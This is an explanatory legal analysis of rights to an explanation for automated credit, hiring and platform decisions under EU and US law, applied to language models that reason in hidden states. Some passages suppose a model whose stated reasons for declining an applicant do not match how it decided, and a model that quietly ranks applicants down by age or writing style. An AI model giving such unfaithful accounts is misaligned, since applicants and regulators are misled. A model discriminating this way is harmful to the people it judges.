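The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the controller used and how it used them to reach the result. It must also be concise and easy to understand. A controller can't avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complex to explain.

The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK could therefore have received much of what the expert listed, including the formula and all her values, and still not have had the explanation the law entitles her to.

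The lender has to produce a short account whether or not a language model writes out its reasoning. Forwarding several pages of the model's chain of thought wouldn't comply, even if every line were faithful, and the lack of a written chain of thought doesn't in itself breach the rule. A faithful log would still make the account much easier to produce, because the lender could summarize it.

The Court also wrote that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This remark, which has attracted lenders, means that a counterfactual explanation might be enough.

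The Court was stricter about the mismatch between the two assessments. If the bureau had used one calculation for the phone company and described another to CK, it had to explain how it reached the result the phone company received.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true. The judges answered only that a different part of Article 15 lets her check that her personal data are correct. They didn't give her the list of other people's scores, or any other way of testing whether the bureau worked as it claimed. An applicant who suspects that an explanation is false will therefore usually need a regulator or a court to find out.

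#### Trade secrets

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

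Secrecy can be the only obstacle to explaining a scorecard's result, since the credit bureau knows the weights but doesn't want to publish them. Secrecy is a smaller part of the problem with latent reasoning, because a developer could give a regulator every parameter of its model and the hidden states from the applicant's case, and the regulator might be no closer to knowing the reason for the decision.

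### Does a counterfactual describe the procedure "actually applied"?

Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed explaining decisions through counterfactuals about seven years earlier, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). As the title suggests, the approach was attractive because nobody has to know how the system works inside. That is also the difficulty, because "actually applied" sounds like a requirement to explain what happened inside the system.

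Suppose the applicant in the loan case used to earn €2,400 a month and now earns €2,200. One system refuses anyone who earns less than €2,400. Another refuses anyone whose salary has recently fallen. If the lender tests either system by raising her current salary to €2,400, the refusal becomes an approval, so the lender can truthfully tell her that €200 more a month would have changed the result. But this counterfactual doesn't tell her which rule the system applied, and her best reply depends on the rule. She might point to her low rent if it was the income threshold, or show that her new job comes with a raise after six months if it was the rule about falling salaries.

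One way to reconcile the two passages is to read the counterfactual remark as being about form. The Court uses "transparent and intelligible" for how a controller must present its explanation. On this reading, the explanation must still describe the procedure actually applied. A lender would then need to know the procedure, and could use a counterfactual to explain it to someone who isn't an engineer.

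Lenders will prefer to read the remark as meaning that a counterfactual is enough on its own. They have a decent argument, because the Court made the remark straight after setting out what the information must describe and didn't add that the controller must know anything more about how the system works.

A middle position seems to fit the judgment best. A counterfactual can be enough, but only if it is true of the system that made the decision, given the data that system had. The bureau's account of equal weighting appears to have failed that test. A language model's fluent answer to "why did you decline her?" could fail it too, because it might have little to do with how the model made the decision. A lender that reruns the actual model with altered data would have a better case, without having to read any hidden states. This is an inference, since the judges were considering a credit score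 with factors that somebody had chosen.

Even this moderate standard would require a lender to run its tests at the time of the decision, or make sure that it can still use the version of the model it used then, because developers often replace their models. If the model changes in March, after the decision, and the applicant asks for an explanation in April, tests on the new model describe a procedure that the lender never applied to her, which is close to what went wrong in CK's case.

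Language models also commonly generate words partly at random, so the same file might produce "decline" nine times in ten and "approve" the tenth. A single rerun therefore proves very little. If the model declined an application that it would usually approve, chance was part of the procedure actually applied, and an honest explanation would have to mention it.

### What regulators have punished

German regulators have fined at least two companies over unexplained credit refusals. On 31 May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to the Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank's system had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring procedure, according to the law firm MTR Legal. The authority thought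 the bank should have told him the main reasons for the rejection.

"Main reasons" is close to the "principal reasons" that US law requires. The Berlin authority also relied on Article 22(3), which covers human intervention and the right to contest a decision but doesn't mention explanations. It seems to have assumed that people can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, which the Court of Justice said explicitly almost two years later.

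The Hamburg data protection authority reported a fine in a similar case on 30 September 2025, seven months after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) describes how the financial company's algorithms rejected credit card applications from creditworthy people without human oversight. Applicants who asked for an explanation got boilerplate, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

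Both companies sent boilerplate, which is the easiest mistake to detect because a regulator only has to read the letter. Detecting that a specific, personal-sounding explanation is wrong takes far more work, because the regulator has to test the system that made the decision. The fines therefore give little guidance on whether an explanation must be faithful. They may even encourage companies to vary their letters without making them more accurate, since a language model can write a different, plausible letter to every rejected applicant at almost no cost.

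### What regulators have accepted

The EU's data protection authorities adopted joint guidelines in 2018, and the Court relied on them in CK's case. The guidelines are fairly flexible about how controllers explain a decision. Under the guidelines, controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, but they don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. When they tell people how the processing could affect them, they should give "real, tangible examples".

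The most detailed official treatment of explanation methods is the UK guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020). The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance distinguishes explaining how an organisation designed and ran its system responsibly (the process) from explaining why a particular person got a particular result (the outcome). It encourages organisations to use interpretable models where practical. They should use a "black box" model only after considering the risks, and only with additional tools that make its results explainable enough for the purpose.

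Those tools, which include feature attribution, counterfactual explanations and simpler models that imitate the complex one, are all forms of post-hoc reconstruction. The guidance warns that such methods have limits and may mislead, but it doesn't reject them. The CFPB's withdrawn footnote on approximations was similar, but less encouraging in tone.

The guidance has modest weight today. It was never binding, and it predates companies' use of language models for this sort of work. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't bind British courts because the UK had already left the EU, and Parliament loosened the UK's own rules on automated decisions in 2025. Still, the guidance shows what one regulator considered reasonable when UK law had nearly the same wording as the EU's.

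### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a separate right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

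These high-risk systems are the ones listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems for recruitment. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes.

Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. The GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't cover a loan refusal by an underwriter who relied on a model's incomplete summary of the applicant's letter. Under Article 86, the lender would have to tell the applicant what part the model played, and she might then think to ask whether the underwriter had read her letter.

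The article is less demanding in other respects. It doesn't use the phrase "actually applied", and a lender could probably describe the model's role and the main elements of the decision without knowing much about how the model works. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source of that right for fully automated refusals.

#### Has it started to apply?

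The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. For the systems in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus didn't amend it, so its right to an explanation has formally existed since August 2026.

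Applicants probably can't make much use of Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. One could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and doesn't need the classification rule, but that argument seems weak.

The Act also has a transitional rule, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only once somebody significantly changes its design after that date. Read literally, this exempts every private lender's existing system until at least December 2027, and possibly for much longer. The preamble to the Omnibus discusses this grace period mainly as relief for developers, who would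 otherwise need new certificates. Although the text favours the lender, a court might therefore hesitate to let the grace period defeat an individual's right to an explanation.

The exemption is likely to last longer for old technology. A bank may keep the same scorecard for years. A lender that uses a language model will probably replace it soon, and the new model could well count as a significant change.

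#### The other omnibus

A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The European Commission's November 2025 version would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. It would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help online lenders, who have never been sure they can rely on the contract exception.

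The proposal isn't law. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position in a Council of the EU press release of 21 October, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the next step was talks with the European Parliament. Until those talks produce a final text, Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of Article 15 remain unchanged.

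### The loan application in Europe

If no human reconsidered the model's "decline" in the loan case, Article 22 applies and the applicant can ask the lender for an explanation.

The lender can easily describe which documents it gave the model, what instructions it wrote, and what it did with the answer. These parts of the procedure were "actually applied", and describing them takes no insight into hidden states. But the description would be the same for every applicant, so on its own it would look a lot like the replies that led to the German fines. The instructions also show only what the lender asked the model to do. Even if the lender told it to ignore the quality of the applicant's writing, she can't be sure that it did.

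The Court also wants her to understand which of her data the lender used. With a scorecard, those are the data that earned or lost points. A language model takes in the whole file, including every payment and every sentence of the letter, so "we used your statements and your letter" is true but of little use to her. To give a more useful answer, the lender has to test which parts affected the result.

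Suppose that, in the tests, the model approves her only when the lender both fills in the missing pay and restores her old salary. The lender could tell her this in one sentence. She would learn more from it than from "gap in employment; income", because she would know that explaining the gap won't be enough by itself. She can't change either fact, so the answer gives her little recourse, but it does help her contest the decision, which is the purpose the Court had in mind. She can ask for a human reviewer, point to the paragraph in her letter about the gap, and argue that her new salary covers the repayments.

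The answer might still be incomplete. Perhaps the model would also have approved her, with the same gap and the same salary, if she had written the letter in more polished English. Both counterfactuals would then be true, and the lender could report only the harmless one, because it never tested the other or preferred not to mention it. That shouldn't satisfy the Court, which read the right as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure. The omission might also hide a breach of Article 22(4), which bars automated decisions based on ethnic origin and other sensitive data except under narrow conditions.

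The applicant couldn't discover this from the lender's letter, but a data protection authority could, at least in principle. The GDPR lets the authority demand all the information it needs from the lender, and from a developer that processes the data on the lender's behalf. The authority could have the lender run her file again with a rewritten letter and see whether the answer changes.

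## Making the employer prove its reasons: employment law

A rejected job applicant in the United States usually has to bring a discrimination claim before the employer must give a reason and defend it, whereas a European loan applicant can ask for an explanation without alleging wrongdoing.

Some people think this burden of proof can achieve much of what a right to explanation would. An employer that could lose in court because it can't explain a decision has good reason to keep records, buy a system it can explain, or leave the decision to a person. Legislators don't have to define an adequate explanation, because an employer without one risks losing the case.

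### What applicants learn when they are rejected

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers employers as well as lenders. If an employer wants to buy a report on an applicant, such as a background check, from an outside company, it must tell her in a separate document and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so that she can dispute any mistakes. After rejecting her, it must send a second notice, naming the company and stating that the company didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. The Act doesn't require the employer to give those reasons either.

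New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates 10 business days' notice. The notice has to list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, but the employer writes that list before the tool has assessed anyone. The audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity and don't have to cover age. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called the city's approach to enforcement ineffective, and that the city has issued its first real fines since then.

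Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect, including using zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Colorado and California have their own rules on notifying applicants.

An applicant in New York may know that software assessed her, and may be able to look up how often it selects women compared with men, but she still won't know why it turned her down.

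### What happens in an American court

The usual method for deciding these cases comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, and later refused to rehire him. It cited his part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The Supreme Court set out three steps:

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he was qualified, and that the employer rejected him and went on looking for people with similar qualifications.
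2. The employer gives a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason.
3. The applicant tries to prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning that it isn't the real one.

At the second step, under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), an employer only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason. It doesn't have to persuade the court that this was the true reason, and the applicant still has to prove discrimination. But a lawyer's argument doesn't count as evidence, and the reason must be specific enough to give the applicant a fair chance to rebut it. If the employer offers nothing and the court accepts the applicant's initial case, the employer loses.

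Applicants often try to prove pretext by showing that the employer changed its story. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), Sears had given different reasons at different times for not hiring a Hispanic applicant, and a federal appeals court held that this was itself evidence of pretext. A jury that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

The Supreme Court explained the reasoning behind this approach in *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978). People rarely act "in a totally arbitrary manner", especially in business, so if an employer rejects a qualified applicant and no lawful reason explains the decision, the real reason was probably unlawful.

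That inference is weaker for a language model, which might rank an applicant lower because of her CV's layout or a randomly chosen token. An employer could argue that an unexplained ranking is more likely to be noise than prejudice. The applicant can reasonably reply that the employer is in the best position to find out what its system did. The Supreme Court relied on a similar point in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), when it let juries infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation.

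### A ranking with no reasons attached

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for an accounts manager job. A language model scores them, reasoning mostly in hidden states, and a recruiter interviews the top 40. A 52-year-old with twenty years' experience ranks 140th and gets a form rejection email. She learns that the company hired a 31-year-old with much less experience, and she sues for age discrimination. (Lower courts generally use the same three steps for age claims.) The company now needs a legitimate reason for rejecting her.

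The employer could say that the applicant ranked 140th and that it interviewed only 40 people. That reason is true and easy to prove. Employers have long relied on test scores in much the same way, so a court might well accept it at the second step.

But a rank is arguably the decision itself rather than a reason for it. In *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), which did not involve artificial intelligence, a federal appeals court accepted subjective reasons only if the employer gave a clear and reasonably specific factual basis for them. It said that "I did not like his appearance" might not be enough, but that citing the applicant's uncombed hair and dandruff would be. A language model's score without an explanation looks more like the first answer.

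The company could instead offer the criteria it put in the model's instructions, such as experience with budgets and a record of managing staff. Those criteria are lawful, but the model may not have followed them. If the applicant is stronger than most of the 40 interviewees on every listed criterion, the list supports her case more than the company's.

A third option is to prompt the model now for an explanation. The output might be that she had too little recent management experience. The same prompt next week might produce a different reason, such as short spells in two earlier jobs. If the company gives the first reason to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints, and the second in court, a jury could treat the change as evidence of a pretext for discrimination, even if nobody lied. A careful lawyer would probably tell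 the company not to use the model's explanations at all, or to say as little as possible until it has tested them.

The recruiter might also read the CV after the complaint arrives and find a good reason to reject it. That reason would be irrelevant to whether the company discriminated, because it played no part in the decision. The Supreme Court held in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) that an employer can't defend a discriminatory dismissal with misconduct it discovered later, though that misconduct can reduce what the employee recovers.

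Somebody has to testify to whichever reason the company picks. The recruiter can describe the process but not the model's reasoning, and the developer's engineers, who may know more about the model, have never seen this application. Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for about a year and, once somebody files a charge, to keep the relevant ones until the case ends. The rules were meant for records such as application forms and interview notes, and it isn't obvious that they require a company to preserve a version of a model or its hidden states.

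A more serious difficulty for the applicant is that many courts ask only whether the employer honestly believed its reason, even if mistakenly. A recruiter who trusted the ranking and never noticed the applicant's age can honestly say that she followed the scores. If the model did mark down older people, it's hard to say whose intention to discriminate the applicant could prove. An opaque model could then protect the employer, which is the opposite of what the burden of proof is meant to do. Some legislators have noticed this problem. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

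### Challenging the system's overall effect

American law has a second kind of discrimination claim, called disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that the employer intended to discriminate. The applicant challenges a practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others.

Say that 200 of the 400 applicants were over 40, and that 10 of them got interviews, along with 30 of the 200 younger people. The selection rates are 5% and 15%, so the older group's rate is a third of the younger group's. (Federal agencies have a rule of thumb for race and sex that treats anything below four-fifths as a warning sign.)

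Opacity helps the employer less here. An applicant suing over a racial or sex disparity normally has to identify the particular practice that caused it. But if she can show that the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act lets her challenge the whole process as one practice. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

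The employer could try to meet this burden by showing that people with high scores perform better once hired, which doesn't require understanding the model's reasoning. The employer's heaviest burden in American law therefore concerns the system in general, and an employer could meet it in full without knowing why the 52-year-old ranked 140th.

Age claims differ slightly because the employer has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. With a latent-reasoning model, the employer may not know what the factor was. It could cite "overall suitability, as judged by the model", but the model may have judged suitability partly by age.

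The federal government has backed away from these claims. An April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memo that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, and 14 state attorneys general declared the doctrine lawful and enforceable that September, as Mills reports. Private applicants can still bring such claims.

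### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of these rules is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used the software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

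Workday argued that it wasn't covered because its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the case to continue. In *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, Karasik, Maatman and Schaller take the ruling to mean that screening vendors may be liable. The theory is that a vendor acts as the employer's agent if the employer gives it part of the job of rejecting applicants. This matters for explanations because the vendor is more likely than the employer to have the model and its records.

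In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other people can join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* describes four more plaintiffs over 40, who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were nearly always rejected without an interview. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 the judge also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California.

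More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break it up and refuse class status for the other claims, which could involve millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. Each customer decides whether to turn those features on. The plaintiffs report the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. Their expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday handed over don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

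No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, but the dispute shows a weakness in the burden-of-proof approach. The employer or vendor has to explain itself only after the applicants have shown that there is something to explain, and in this case the applicants are still arguing about whether software processed their applications.

### The Eightfold suit

In January 2026, job-seekers Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and California law. Eightfold's software scores applicants for large employers. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs claim only that Eightfold used its algorithm in secret, not that the algorithm was biased.

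*Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc complaint* (2026) describes how the scoring allegedly works. A language model compares the applicant's CV with the job description. The system then calculates factors such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, and how closely she resembles people who did well in the job. It combines these into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and ranks the applicants. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold also uses outside sources, including LinkedIn and GitHub, and that employers often discard low-ranked applications before a human sees them.

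If the score is a "consumer report", Eightfold's customers would need the applicant's permission before getting one, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She would learn much more from a copy that showed a low score for "skill overlap" than from a form email. She could also dispute mistakes, such as a wrong job title taken from an old web page. It's less clear how she would dispute a prediction about her future career, since the events it predicts haven't happened yet.

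Applicants can ask a reporting agency directly for their file, but the Act lets the agency leave out scores and other predictors. A company whose model computes a score in hidden states might have nothing to put in the report except that score.

The case is now in federal court, where Eightfold filed a motion to dismiss in April. It argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). No court seems to have ruled on the question yet. The CFPB backed a reading similar to the plaintiffs' in a 2024 circular but withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

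### A heavier burden in Europe

The European Court of Justice dealt with an opaque pay system in the 1989 *Danfoss* case. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage and added supplements based on criteria such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could see how much they got but not how the company had applied the criteria. On average, women earned 6.85% less than men.

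A woman in that position can't tell which criterion worked against her. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that across a relatively large number of employees women earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. Otherwise she would have no effective way to enforce her right to equal pay.

EU directives have since extended the basic rule to hiring and to other grounds of discrimination, including age and ethnic origin. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. *Burdine* requires much less of an American employer, which only has to put a lawful reason into evidence. In the example of the accounts manager, "she came 140th" would hardly be enough under the EU rule, because it does not show whether age affected the ranking.

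*Danfoss* fits a latent-reasoning model rather well, since nobody outside the system (and perhaps nobody at all) can see how it applied its criteria. But a rejected applicant would struggle to gather the statistics needed to rely on it. Employees can pool their payslips, often with a union's help, while a rejected applicant doesn't know who the other applicants were.

Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer in her forties, applied to a German company, Speech Design, for a job as a software developer. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised a similar job soon afterwards, and rejected her again. It didn't tell her why or whether it had hired somebody else. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin.

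In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law gave a rejected job applicant no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But a court could count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. It could also consider that the company didn't dispute her qualifications and had twice declined to interview her.

A European employer's silence can therefore count against it before it has to prove anything, but silence isn't decisive. Meister lost when the case went back to Germany.

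### Uber, Ola and the drivers' data

Drivers for ride-hailing apps have got further with data protection law. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided cases that British and Portuguese drivers had brought against Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that a team of employees had reviewed these decisions, so they weren't solely automated. The court found no proof that the human involvement had been much more than symbolic, and held that the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions.

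The court also ordered disclosure about more routine decisions. Uber had to explain how its systems allocated rides and set fares, and Ola had to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. The companies had to tell drivers the main factors and how those factors counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand a decision and check whether it was correct and lawful, but they didn't have to hand over their algorithms. The court didn't accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold all this information. Later that year another Dutch court found that Uber still hadn't complied properly for two drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

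These rulings came almost two years before the Court of Justice recognised a right to explanation in CK's case, and they took much the same approach. They also show how workers could use such a right to get evidence of discrimination, since the workers didn't have to produce that evidence to be entitled to an explanation.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber almost €825 million over how it deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and could permanently remove those whose ratings stayed low, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform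 people in advance. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### Written reasons under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than any of the rules above, but only for people who work through apps. They can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The word "supported" avoids most of the argument over whether a decision was "solely" automated, because it covers decisions a manager makes by following a score.

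For the most serious decisions, such as suspending or closing an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons without waiting for a request. The worker must receive them no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

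The deadline for written reasons could make the burden of proof more effective. An employee can show that an employer changed its reasons only if the employer gave some earlier, and a form email doesn't give any. A platform that has already stated its reasons will find it harder to invent better ones after the worker complains. If its model reasons in hidden states, the platform must either work out the reasons by the deadline or rely on grounds that the human decision-maker can state herself.

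Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian article that draws on EUobserver's survey. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. France has said it will be late, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported the day before the deadline in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

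The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has written it into national law. A courier in Berlin still has to rely on the GDPR. The directive also does little for people a platform turns away. During recruitment they can get general information about the automated systems it uses, but only people already working for the platform have a right to written reasons. Candidates rejected by an ordinary employer may eventually get a similar right from Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers recruitment systems.

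### The people who never sue

Relying on the burden of proof has an obvious weakness, because most rejected applicants never get far enough to shift it to the employer. The 52-year-old in the example happened to discover who got the job. Normally an applicant receives a form email or nothing, and doesn't know whether software ranked her or how it treated similar applicants. In the United States she has only 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 in most states. An employer that expects one lawsuit per ten thousand rejections may decide that explanations aren't worth the money.

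Defenders of the approach reply that one lawsuit can be enough. Discovery, in which American courts let the parties demand documents and testimony from each other, can reveal far more than a letter of reasons would. A plaintiff's expert could examine the scores of thousands of applicants and find a pattern that no individual could have seen. Collective actions let plaintiffs share the cost. And an employer has to be ready to defend every rejection, because it doesn't know which one will end up in court.

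This is a good argument for large employers and widely used software, but Mobley's case shows how slowly it can work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs asked for six more months almost three years after he sued. They said that Workday's documents were late or incomplete and that they had postponed nearly all their depositions. The case will be four years old by the hearing in March 2027. Unless somebody saved the models in use at the time, the experts may have only the models' scores to study.

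Discovery also can't produce reasoning that a model never wrote down. The plaintiffs could demand logs of any written reasoning, though these may not accurately show how the model decided. If the model reasoned in hidden states, they would get scores, instructions and CVs. Those might be enough to prove a pattern across thousands of people, but probably not to show why the model rejected one of them.

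American discrimination law doesn't forbid foolish or arbitrary decisions, so many people would have no claim even if lawsuits worked perfectly. If the model ranked the accounts manager 140th because of the font on her CV, and this had nothing to do with her age or any other protected characteristic, a private employer has generally not broken the law. Public employees sometimes have more protection, which teachers in Houston used to challenge secret performance scores.

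## Barring systems that cannot be explained

The Houston teachers never got an explanation of their scores. In 2017 a federal judge suggested a different remedy: the school district could stop dismissing teachers based on scores that nobody could check. Some people would apply that remedy to every important automated decision. They think an organisation shouldn't let a system make a decision if the organisation can't give the real grounds for it.

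Courts in the United States, France and the EU have each accepted part of this argument. Their cases all concerned public bodies, and none involved a model that reasons in hidden states.

### The Houston teachers

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings. In 2012 the district made low ratings a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

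The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains why a teacher couldn't check her rating. SAS kept its algorithms secret from the district and the teachers, and the district didn't audit the results. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Each score also depended on other teachers' scores, so to correct one, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all the teachers, which might have changed the other scores.

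Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a public employer that dismisses someone with a protected interest in her job must state the cause in enough detail for her to show any error. Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court held that this was unfair. Smith thought the teachers were likewise entitled to a chance to check the evidence. He declined to make SAS reveal its trade secrets and said the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

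The ruling was preliminary and only allowed the due process claim to go forward. Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging anyone. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The case then settled. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

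The ruling is mainly about secrecy. Smith considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly, by its own method and from the right data. A fixed model that reasons in hidden states might well pass that test, since an expert could reproduce its result without knowing the reason for it, while a simple formula would fail if its owner kept it secret.

The duty to state the cause in detail is harder to meet. If a language model reads a teacher's file and returns "ineffective", running it again and getting the same word doesn't help the teacher find the mistake.

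### Algorithms that French officials must be able to explain

France's constitutional court went further the following year. A group of senators had challenged a new law that let public authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The senators argued that if an algorithm kept learning, officials wouldn't know the rules behind their own decisions.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but read it strictly. The authority must define the rules and criteria in advance. It must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the main features. If describing them would reveal protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Nor may it rely on the algorithm alone to decide an appeal made within the administration.

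The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. The judges concluded from this that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

That prohibition wouldn't cover a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training. (It might if the system kept notes on past cases and used them in later ones.) But the prohibition follows from the duty to explain, which applies whether or not the model is still learning. An authority hasn't met that duty if it can't tell someone why a fixed model turned her down.

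The requirement to define the criteria in advance creates a similar problem. Officials can write the criteria into the model's instructions, but they can't be sure that it applied only those. So a French tax office probably couldn't let such a model reject a claim for tax relief on its own. It could still use the model to advise an official, because the ruling covers only decisions that rest solely on an algorithm.

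### Air passengers and self-learning systems

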